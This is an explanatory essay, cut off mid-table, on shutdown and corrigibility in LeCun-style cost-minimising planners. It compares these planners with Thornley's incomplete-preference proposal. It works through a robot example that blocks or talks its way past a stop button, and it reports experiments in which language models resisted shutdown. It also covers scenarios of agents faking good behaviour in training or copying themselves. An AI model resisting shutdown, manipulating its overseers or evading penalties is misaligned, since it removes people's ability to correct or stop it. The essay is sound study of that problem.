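# Complete and incomplete preferences in AI systems that plan by minimising a cost, and what they mean for corrigibility

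## What is a cost module, and what does it mean for preferences to be complete?

Before it acts, an AI system that plans has to predict what each possible course of action would lead to and judge which result is best. In one family of designs, the system computes a number, called a cost, for each predicted situation and looks for the actions that keep that number small. Yann LeCun, a co-founder of AMI Labs and former chief AI scientist at Meta, calls this objective-driven AI. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He argues for objective-driven AI partly because designers could build safety rules into the cost from the start.

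A separate line of research, closer to philosophy and economics, concerns shutdown. People may need to shut down a capable system that has gone wrong, but a system that ranks every outcome against every other will often prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, therefore proposes training agents to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so that they have no preference about when they are shut down. This looks hard to combine with planning by minimising a cost, because a cost gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared. How serious the conflict is depends on what a cost module computes and what it means for a ranking to be complete.

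### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the fullest statement of the design. It is a position paper describing a machine that someone might build, and LeCun says that almost all of the ideas in it are older than the paper.

In a robot that packs boxes in a warehouse, the perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, such as where the boxes are and how full the battery is. The world model predicts how that state would change if the robot took a given action. The cost module assigns a single number to each current or predicted state. The actor acts as the planner by proposing sequences of actions and searching for the one with the lowest predicted cost. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. LeCun calls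 the cost "energy" and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort, but the mathematics is the same whether or not the machine feels anything.

One round of planning runs as follows.

1. The perception module computes a representation of the current state, s[0], and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on up to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow. It applies the rule s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) again and again, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next.
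4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores add up to a total: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor changes the proposed actions so as to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times before the search settles on a cheap sequence.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of that sequence, or the first few. Then it looks at the world again and the whole round restarts.
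7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve as training data.

Control engineers have long used this scheme, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model, and part of its cost, from data. It also differs from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards from its surroundings. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the planner already has the cost function, so it can calculate the cost of an action without taking it. LeCun favours using gradients for the search in step 5. This is possible because every module is differentiable, which means the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. If the actions are discrete, the system can use tree search or another method instead.

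The seven steps assume that the world model predicts a single future, but a real one would often predict several, so the planner needs a rule for scoring them together. Dawid and LeCun speak of minimising the expected cost, which is the average over the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. LeCun's Harvard lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), also allow for planning on the worst case. A planner could also penalise variance, so that it avoids risky plans even when their average is good. These rules can pick different plans from the same costs.

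The second complication is that some actions do not pass through the loop. LeCun also describes a reactive mode, in which a policy module maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns from the results of earlier planning, much as a driver learns with practice to steer without deliberating.

### Inside the cost module

The cost of a state s is the sum of two parts:

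C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost. Designers write its terms into the machine, and training doesn't change them. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on its joints, dangerous heat and low battery, as well as for curiosity and the company of humans. He insists that the intrinsic cost stay fixed to prevent what he calls an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

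TC is the trainable cost, or critic. It mainly forecasts intrinsic costs that lie too far ahead for the world model to simulate without heavy computation. To train it, the system retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost that followed some time later from memory, then adjusts the critic until its forecast from that state is close to that cost. The critic can also steer the machine towards a subgoal of a larger task.

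The numbers u and v are the weights. Suppose the packing robot has one term that counts unpacked boxes, with weight 1, and another that counts units of energy used, with weight 0.5. A state with two unpacked boxes and three units of energy used has a cost of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The weights determine how the robot trades one term off against the other. With these weights, it would use up to two units of energy to pack one more box.

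The configurator sets the weights and can change them from one task to the next. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a university lecture that summarises LeCun's paper of the same title, likewise says that the weights let the agent concentrate on different subgoals at different times. This is in slight tension with the demand for a fixed intrinsic cost. The equations hold each term ICᵢ constant but let its weight uᵢ vary, and a term with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the plan. A safety term that nobody can rewrite could therefore still lose its influence if the configurator lowered its weight.

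In his later talks LeCun divides the cost by purpose. The Harvard slides define a task objective, which measures how far a state is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, made up of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner looks for actions that minimise both. The guardrail costs apply to every state along the predicted path, so passing through a dangerous state raises a plan's cost even if the plan ends in a good state. LeCun has said the guardrails would include subservience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules such as not running people over, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. A readiness to accept the stop button would presumably belong under subservience.

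It is less clear how guardrails affect the choice of plan. The planner may add guardrail costs to task costs and minimise the total, in which case a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail. The 2022 equations fit this reading. But AMI Labs describes its systems as planning to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", and in optimisation "subject to" normally introduces a hard constraint, which rules out any plan that violates it, however good the plan is otherwise. The two kinds of guardrail produce different rankings, so they need separate treatment.

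### Preferences and the four axioms

Before we can ask whether a machine's preferences are complete, we need a definition of "preference" that applies to machines. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X in a choice between the two. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose randomly, sometimes X and sometimes Y. Thornley doesn't claim that this definition captures everything we ordinarily mean by "preference", but behaviour is what matters to someone who wants to be able to switch a machine off.

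An option can be a certain outcome or a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A plan is a lottery whenever the world model predicts more than one possible future for it. X ≽ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows if an agent's preferences over lotteries obey a few simple rules, which textbooks now usually present as four.

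- Completeness: for every X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. Offered a tidy warehouse or a full battery, the robot ranks one above the other or holds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A robot that prefers three packed boxes to two, and two to one, also prefers three to one.
- Independence: X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0. Someone who prefers mint ice cream to vanilla also prefers an even chance of mint or pistachio to an even chance of vanilla or pistachio.
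- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse. A robot that prefers three packed boxes to two, and two to a broken conveyor belt, will accept some risk of breaking the belt for the sake of the third box, provided the risk is small enough.

An agent that obeys all four acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so the theorem is relevant to LeCun's planner.

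Continuity, perhaps the least obvious of the four, rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects it to the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that for any number, some whole number is at least as large. Where this property holds, enough small quantities add up to at least as much as any large one. A designer who wants obedience to the stop button to outrank any amount of packing therefore has a reason to give up Continuity.

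Philosophers have criticised the axioms as rules for rational people. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, counts Lara Buchak among the critics of Independence and Larry Temkin among those of Transitivity, and the mathematician Robert Aumann studied utility theory without Completeness as early as 1962. Someone building a machine can set that dispute aside and ask which axioms a given mechanism obeys, and whether breaking one of them produces behaviour that people want. Thornley calls this approach constructive decision theory, and he uses simple formal conditions from the study of rational choice as targets for training.

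### Indifference and gaps

Completeness permits ties but rules out another way of lacking a preference. The two look alike in a single choice, because the agent picks at random in both cases. We can tell them apart by slightly improving one of the options and offering the choice again.

A customer offered two identical cups of coffee has no reason to favour either, but will take the left one every time if it comes with a free biscuit. This is indifference, a tie that breaks if either option gets any better or worse. Two options tied in this way have exactly the same value to the chooser, and Completeness allows for such ties.

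Thornley's example of the other case is an ice cream shop. On Monday the shop has pistachio and plain mint, and he chooses between them at random. On Tuesday the choice is between pistachio and mint choc chip, and he still chooses at random. On Wednesday the choice is between mint choc chip and plain mint, and he always takes mint choc chip. So he prefers mint choc chip to plain mint but not to pistachio, even though he had seemed to value pistachio and plain mint equally on Monday.

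If pistachio and mint had been equal on Monday, the chips would have given him a preference on Tuesday. They did not, so the two flavours were unranked rather than equal. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning a lack of preference that survives at least some improvement or worsening of one of the options. An agent's preferences are incomplete if and only if they contain at least one such gap. All three choices are needed to show the gap, because without Wednesday's it would be possible that the chips make no difference to him.

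Thornley writes that he would have chosen the pistachio if the shop had put raisins in the mint, so his gap survives the addition of chocolate chips but not raisins. A gap only has to survive some change for preferences to be incomplete, so a narrow gap is enough, although its width may matter a great deal for what a designer can do with it. Thornley's proposal for AI agents, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), places a gap between any two runs of the agent that end at different times.

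### The shutdown problem

The reason for wanting such gaps is the shutdown problem. In Thornley's formulation, which Thorstad and Benavoli and colleagues also set out, this is the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, because a machine that never does anything meets the other two.

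A robot may resist being switched off without malice or fear of death, because it can usually finish more of its task by staying on, whatever the task is. Benavoli and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad thinks people draw too much from this argument. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what humans want. Staying on may serve one of them without serving the set as a whole, depending on what the goals are and how much each weighs. This objection fits LeCun's design closely, because a cost module is a set of goals with explicit weights, and a designer could try to choose terms and weights that favour compliance.

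Current AI systems sometimes fail to stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven current models a tool to verify who had sent the requests. No model complied in every scenario, and the least compliant kept working, postponed stopping or refused in 11.7% of trials on one set of tasks. These were language models rather than planners with a cost module, so the result doesn't show how LeCun's machine would behave.

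An agent is shutdownable if it shuts down when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause the order. The packing robot is shutdownable if it works normally until someone presses the button, then stops, and never spends effort influencing whether someone presses it.

A shutdown-seeking agent prefers to be off. Designers can produce one quite easily. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a recipe from earlier work, which gives the agent zero reward in the shutdown state and a negative reward in every other state. In terms of cost, every step before shutdown adds to the total, so the lowest-cost plan is to switch off at once. Such an agent is fairly safe but of little use for packing boxes. It also breaks the rule against causing the button press. Thorstad leaves that rule out of his own version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions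 would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

Corrigibility requires more than shutdownability. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it changes. Suppose the wire to a packing robot's stop button comes loose. A shutdownable robot may carry on packing, since no order has reached it and it did nothing to cause the fault. A corrigible robot would tend to mend the wire. It would also let its programmers change its goals, not only turn it off. Proposals based on incomplete preferences aim at shutdownability. Thornley says this of his own proposal, POST, so its success would still leave most of that list to other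 methods.

### Allow or Resist

A small numerical example, adapted from Thornley's example of an agent that makes paperclips, lets us compare designs. The packing robot has at most two steps of work ahead of it and can pack at most three boxes. Its cost module assigns a cost of 1 to each box still unpacked at shutdown. In LeCun's notation, this is a single intrinsic term with a weight of 1 and no critic. The cost is counted only in the final state, so the total F is the number of boxes left unpacked. The cost covers only the task and includes no guardrail or term for obedience.

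The robot predicts that a person wants to shut it down after the first step. It has two plans, Allow and Resist. Under Allow, it packs one box in the first step and two more in the second if it is still running. The shutdown order will most likely arrive in time, but it may come late. Under Resist, the robot spends the first step trying to block the order and packs nothing, then packs two boxes in the second step if it is still running. The blocking will probably work, but it may fail.

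| Plan | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | probability 0.9, cost 2 | probability 0.1, cost 0 |
| Resist | probability 0.1, cost 3 | probability 0.9, cost 1 |

Each row is a lottery over two trajectories. A trajectory is one possible course of the robot's operation up to shutdown, and its length is the time at which shutdown happens. Both lengths are possible under either plan. For each length, Resist leaves one more box unpacked than Allow, but it raises the chance of a second working step from 0.1 to 0.9.

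## Why does a weighted sum of costs leave no gaps, and what follows for the stop button?

The planner compares Allow with Resist by giving each plan a number, so its ranking cannot contain gaps, whatever the cost terms measure.

### One number for each option

Let F(X) be the total cost the planner assigns to option X. Lower costs are better, so the planner ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when F(X) ≤ F(Y). Of any two real numbers, one is less than or equal to the other, so the planner can rank every pair of options, and its preferences are complete. If F(X) ≤ F(Y) and F(Y) ≤ F(Z), then F(X) ≤ F(Z), so its preferences are also transitive.

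A weighted sum leaves no gaps because improving either of two tied options breaks the tie. Suppose that X and Y tie and that Y⁺ is a slightly better version of Y. Then F(X) = F(Y) and F(Y⁺) < F(Y), so F(Y⁺) < F(X). In the ice cream example, pistachio would need the same number as both plain mint and mint choc chip while the two mints had different numbers, which is impossible. Thornley concludes that real numbers are a poor way to represent such preferences, which he considers perfectly possible. But a planner that chooses by comparing numbers can't have them.

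This argument doesn't depend on how the planner arrives at its number. Independence and Continuity do. They hold when the number is the expected cost, E, because the expected cost of a mixture is the average of the expected costs of its parts:

E(pX + (1 − p)Z) = pE(X) + (1 − p)E(Z)

For Independence, we write the same equation with Y in place of X and subtract it from the original. The Z terms cancel and leave p[E(X) − E(Y)]. Since p is above 0, this has the same sign as E(X) − E(Y), so mixing in Z never changes which option has the lower cost.

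For Continuity, suppose X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, with expected costs x < y < z. A mixture that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise has a lower expected cost than Y when p is above (z − y)/(z − x), and a higher one when p is below it. This threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, so some mixtures are better than Y and others are worse, as Continuity requires. In the conveyor belt example, if three packed boxes cost 0, two cost 1 and a broken belt costs 100, the threshold is 99/100, so the robot will risk the belt to pack a third box whenever the chance of breaking it is below one in a hundred.

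A planner that compares plans only by their worst-case cost satisfies Completeness and Transitivity but violates Independence and Continuity. Suppose X costs 1, Y costs 2 and Z costs 5. The planner prefers X to Y, but if each is mixed half and half with Z, both mixtures have a worst case of 5 and tie, which violates Independence. It also violates Continuity, because even a tiny chance of Z makes a mixture of X and Z worse than Y. Making a planner more cautious changes which plans it ranks highest, but it doesn't create gaps in the ranking.

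### Adding up many terms

When a cost module has dozens of terms, a plan can be better on one term and worse on another. Suppose plan A leaves two boxes unpacked and uses three units of energy, while plan B leaves one box unpacked and uses six units. Neither plan is better on both terms, so an agent that did not trade boxes off against energy would leave them unranked, which is a gap in its preferences.

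A weighted sum combines unpacked boxes and energy use into a single number, so any two plans can be compared. Suppose an unpacked box has weight 1 and a unit of energy has weight w. Plan A, which leaves two boxes unpacked and uses three units of energy, costs 2 + 3w. Plan B, which leaves one box unpacked and uses six units, costs 1 + 6w. The two costs are equal only when w is 1/3. With the packing robot's weight of 0.5, they are 3.5 and 4, so the planner chooses A. Changing the weight replaces one complete ranking with another. Adding more terms or a trained critic also leaves the ranking complete, because the result is still a single number.

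### Why the robot resists

The expected costs of the two plans are:

Allow: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Resist: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

The planner picks the option with the lower cost, so the robot blocks the button. Thornley's original example in *The Shutdown Problem* uses utility gained instead of work left undone, with 1.2 for leaving the button alone and 1.8 for blocking it. Subtracting each from 3 gives the costs above.

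The cost module has no term for survival or for staying switched on. The robot resists because giving up one box raises its chance of packing two by 0.8, an expected net gain of 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 boxes.

### The price of a button charge

The obvious fix is a guardrail term that adds c to the cost whenever the robot touches the stop button. Suppose Resist involves covering the button, and the term applies whether or not this works. The expected cost of Resist rises to 1.2 + c, so the robot allows shutdown if c is above 0.6.

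That figure depends on how many boxes the robot can pack in the second step. If that number is y instead of two, the robot expects to pack 1 + 0.1y boxes under Allow and 0.9y under Resist. The gain from resisting is therefore 0.8y − 1, and the charge has to exceed it.

| Boxes the robot could pack in step 2 | Charge must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 100 | 79 |

A designer who tested the robot on small jobs and set the charge at 1 would see it comply every time. The robot would start to resist once the second step offered more than two and a half boxes.

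A fixed charge is enough if the designer can limit the total task cost. If that total always lies between 0 and some number M, the expected task costs of two plans can't differ by more than M, so a charge above M outweighs any gain from touching the button. The original robot can pack at most three boxes, so any charge above 3 will do, whatever the probabilities. Capping the cost of each step is not enough, because LeCun's planner adds up costs over all the steps it predicts, and the total can still grow as the robot plans further ahead.

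Benavoli and colleagues reach the same condition with a model in which the robot gets a bonus for following the person's instruction about shutdown. The bonus must be larger than the biggest difference the task can make. If the robot has several tasks, the bonus must grow with their number, so no fixed bonus covers every case. An infinite bonus would also fail, because infinity plus any task value is still infinity, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. A very large finite weight can imitate strict priority for the stop button, but only while the tasks stay within the limit its designer assumed.

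Setting the charge far too high as a precaution would make the robot give up useful work near the button to avoid risks that nobody minds. With a charge of 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand risk of brushing against the button by accident counts as much as leaving a box unpacked.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, have a more basic objection to penalties of this kind. The penalty leaves the agent's reason for resisting in place, so the agent has an incentive to look for an unusual method that gets the same result but isn't covered by the penalty's definition. They consider any program that runs such a search dangerous, even if its designers expect the search to fail. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

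Suppose the packing robot has a third, fairly ordinary plan, Persuade, in which it spends the first step telling the person that a sudden stop would jam the conveyor belt. If this works as often as covering the button, its expected cost is 1.2. The robot never touches the button, so the charge c doesn't apply, and raising c has no effect on the choice between Persuade and Allow. *Corrigibility* was about agents in general, but the objection fits LeCun's design well, because the actor's function is to search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions.

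A robot could also leave the button alone and start a second robot to finish the work. *Human Control* (2023) guards against this in its formal definition of the shutdown problem, which distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents actually shut down. A penalty for touching the button addresses neither the decision to obey nor the shutdown itself.

### Exact ties

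At a charge of exactly 0.6, Allow and Resist both cost 1.8, so the planner is indifferent. If the chance that blocking works rises from 0.9 to 0.91, the cost of Resist falls to 1.78 and the robot resists. If instead the second step offers slightly less than two boxes, the robot allows shutdown. Thornley calls this kind of balance a knife edge.

A designer can avoid the edge in the choice between Allow and Resist by setting the charge well above 0.6. The edge matters more when the designer rewards shutdown itself, because a reward can be too large as well as too small. Soares and colleagues analyse this case. Their agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility comes from its normal task unless the button is pressed, in which case it gets a fixed amount for shutting down.

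They prove that if the reward for shutdown is low enough, the agent will take an available action that makes a button press less likely, even if it does worse at the task as a result. They also prove that if the reward is high enough, the agent will accept the same kind of loss to make a press more likely. They propose setting the reward equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, so that it gains nothing by influencing whether the button is pressed.

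Suppose we drop the button charge from the packing robot's cost and instead subtract a reward, s, whenever shutdown comes after the first step. The robot now resists shutdown if s is below 0.75. Suppose it can also provoke the person into pressing the button, which is certain to work but takes up the first step, so the robot packs nothing. It does this if s is above 12. Any reward between 0.75 and 12 gives the right behaviour, which is a wide range.

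But the range exists only because the robot has to give up a box to manipulate the shutdown order. If it could block or provoke the order while still packing the first box, it would resist shutdown at any s below 2 and seek it at any s above 2. The only safe reward would be 2, the value of the second step, and it would have to change whenever that value did. A capable agent may find ways to influence people while giving up little, so designers can't count on a wide range.

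### What the shutdown theorems assume

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which implies Completeness. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that their results follow straightforwardly from this assumption and don't rely on any special feature of shutdown.

The theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), a journal article separate from the essay of the same name, cover a wider class of agents. In the First Theorem's setting, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These actions affect what follows only by changing the probability that someone presses the button. The theorem has six conditions.

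- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses that prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
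- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between lotteries that the agent holds equal makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity, as defined earlier.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a correspondingly lower chance of Y, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. The main step of the proof is that, in the first case, preventing a press moves probability from the outcome the agent likes less to the one it likes more, which the agent prefers by Better Chances.

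Completeness is not among the six conditions. The theorem shows what an agent does if it has a preference about the button, but not that it has one. An agent with a gap between the two outcomes could meet all six conditions, and the theorem would not imply that it has any reason to interfere.

The Second Theorem assumes Completeness, Option Set Independence and Transitivity. If an agent that satisfies these conditions lacks a preference between two lotteries, improving or worsening either one creates a preference. Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. For each short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between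 the two, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. By the First Theorem, those preferences can give it a reason to interfere with the button.

An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer some shutdown times to others, simply because it prefers to do its job well. Thornley's later proposal, POST, is meant to prevent preferences about the job from creating preferences about when to shut down.

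With no button charge, the packing robot meets the conditions of both theorems. The cost of a plan doesn't depend on what other plans are available, the planner looks ahead, and the cost counts only boxes. The robot meets the conditions about probabilities because it uses expected cost. But Allow and Resist don't quite fit the setting of the First Theorem, because resisting takes a step that the robot could have spent packing a box. If resisting took no step, Resist would cost 0.2 against 1.8 for Allow, and the theorem would apply directly.

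The Third Theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to resist shutdown. It again assumes Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and adds the condition that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same shutdown time and the same utility at every step. Thornley proves that if such an agent is minimally patient, meaning that it sometimes gives up a smaller gain now for a larger one later, in some cases it will make an early sacrifice to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. For example, a fact-finding agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first may give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

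Making the agent impatient might get it to allow shutdown, but would also make it less useful. If the packing robot valued each box packed in the second step at less than 0.625 of a box packed in the first, it would allow shutdown in the original case. If it could pack 20 boxes in the second step, that value would have to be below 0.0625, which means the robot would rather pack one box in the first step than sixteen in the second.

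### Would an agent want to stop once asked?

A button charge avoids the First Theorem by breaking its condition that the robot is indifferent to attempts at manipulation. Two trajectories that differ only in whether the robot touched the button now have different costs, so the robot prefers the one where it didn't. Its preferences can still be complete. Thornley calls such an aversion a terminal reason to leave the button alone, as distinct from reasons that come from saving time or energy. In the packing case the two kinds of reason add together, and the robot allows shutdown when the box it would lose by resisting, plus the charge c, outweighs the expected gain in the second step: 1 + c > 0.8y.

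Thorstad argues that a request to stop could itself give an agent a reason to stop. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes only what the agent prefers when nobody has asked for anything. He therefore adds an earlier moment at which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and points to two differences a request can make.

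One reason the agent may allow shutdown is that a person's wish to stop it is evidence that carrying on may do harm. Suppose that after a shutdown request the packing robot gives probability q to a fault that will break the conveyor belt if it works a second step, and that its cost module assigns a cost of 100 to a broken belt. The fault adds 90q to the expected cost of Resist and only 10q to that of Allow. The robot allows shutdown once q is above 0.0075, so a 1% suspicion is enough. It doesn't need an aversion to touching the button or a gap in its ranking.

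This requires a cost term for the harm in question. If the cost module counts only boxes, and a broken belt wouldn't affect the count, the request gives the robot no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that someone could reply by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but he argues that this assumption needs a defence, which Thornley's theorems don't provide. He also addresses a narrower problem than Thornley does, which is whether agents would shut down when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

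The other difference is that the trajectory now includes the request. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care whether it touches a button that nobody has mentioned, but may be averse to touching it after someone has told it to stop. A designer could build this into a cost module with a term that adds a cost for every step worked after an order to shut down. The ranking would remain complete, since the term only adds to the total. Benavoli and colleagues show that, in their model, a robot whose utility is a task term plus a shutdown term can both obey orders to stop and refrain from shutting itself down unasked only if the shutdown term depends on whether the person has given the order.

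A penalty for disobeying orders still leaves the packing robot free to prevent them. If it hides the fault that would have led the person to press the button, no order comes and no penalty applies. The argument from evidence handles this case better, because the robot already predicts that somebody wants to shut it down, and that prediction should be almost as strong a warning as the order itself.

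Experiments give Thorstad some support. He discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

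A clear instruction changed what many of these models chose. But the effect depended on details that shouldn't matter to an agent with a settled preference for obeying. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in Schlatter's test resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The trials also involved maths problems, where little was at stake either way.

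Thornley doubts that training can produce an aversion to manipulation that people could rely on. His first worry is that the aversion may be too narrow. If developers penalise an agent for blocking a person's way to the button until it stops, it may have learned to avoid manipulation in general or only to avoid blocking. In the second case, it might still make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Developers could train against each of these in turn, but they can't yet inspect an agent well enough to know whether it has learned the general aversion.

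He also worries that the aversion may be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but gives way when the agent meets an opportunity much larger than any it has seen. The same problem arises when someone sets a button charge for jobs of two boxes and leaves it unchanged for jobs of twenty.

In his essay, Thornley adds that an agent might learn something that merely looks like an aversion. It might come to believe, falsely, that manipulating the button doesn't work, and discover the truth after release. Or it might already have a goal that favours staying on, and behave well in training so that developers don't change that goal. Part of the difficulty, Thornley explains in his work on POST, is that resisting shutdown is a complicated concept that depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by deceiving its user, but not if it avoids one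 by doing good work.

Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore people's wishes, even at the risk of catastrophe. He argues that failing to do everything people want is much less extreme, and gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the theorems as proof that catastrophe is likely. It is less useful to a designer deciding whether to trust a particular machine, who needs some assurance that its concern for people is broad and strong enough.

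LeCun's architecture changes one part of this dispute, because designers write the intrinsic cost themselves. They can read the size of the penalty for touching the button from the equation instead of inferring the strength of an aversion from behaviour. Whether the penalty is large enough then depends on how much the machine can gain from the task. Designers still have to define manipulation in terms of states that the world model has learned to represent. This is harder than penalising contact with the button, because the machine must recognise when its predicted actions would mislead the person who might press it.

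## Does the whole machine have the preferences written in its cost?

A designer can read a penalty off the cost equation, but the equation describes only one module. The machine's behaviour also depends on how the configurator sets the weights, how the planner searches, what the world model predicts and which decisions skip planning. Thornley defines preference by choices, so the whole machine's choices are what matter for shutdown. Those choices may depart from the ranking in the cost, and some departures look a lot like preferential gaps.

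### What current planners minimise

Researchers have so far built parts of LeCun's design. AMI Labs has staked $1.03 billion on the design, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", and he did not discuss products.

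Most of the published planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a world model that predicts a compressed representation of the next camera image instead of the image itself. The representation is a long list of numbers. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the user gives a robot a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted final representation is closest to that of the picture, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences at random, scores them, keeps the best few and samples again near those. Otherwise it follows LeCun's planning loop.

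*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cost and search with a world model of up to 8 billion parameters. On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. *UniJEPA* (2026) uses a slightly different cost, which adds up squared distances to the goal at every predicted step instead of only the last. All three costs consist of what LeCun calls a task objective, with no intrinsic terms for heat or battery charge, no guardrails, and no weights for a configurator to change.

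Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, added guardrails to a JEPA planner outside its cost. One model translates the predicted representations into the vehicle's movements, and another marks unsafe areas in the current image. The planner widens the predicted path by a margin based on past prediction errors, and keeps a manoeuvre only if the widened path stays safe and leaves the vehicle able to stop. In simulated parking of a tractor with a trailer, this cut unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero and raised the success rate from 60.4% to 82.3%. The constraints cover collisions, the edges of the workspace and jackknifing. A stop order from a person would need its own constraint, and a model to detect when a plan violated it.

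### Weights that change between tasks

With an energy weight of 0.5, the packing robot preferred plan A (two boxes unpacked, three units of energy) to plan B (one box, six units). If the configurator lowers the weight to 0.2 for a rush order, A has a cost of 2.6 and B has a cost of 2.2, so the robot chooses B. Each setting gives a complete ranking, but the order of A and B is reversed between them.

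This can make the robot waste energy. Suppose it can switch between the two plans before work starts by rearranging its tools, which uses half a unit of energy.

| Energy weight | Cost of keeping the current plan | Cost of swapping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
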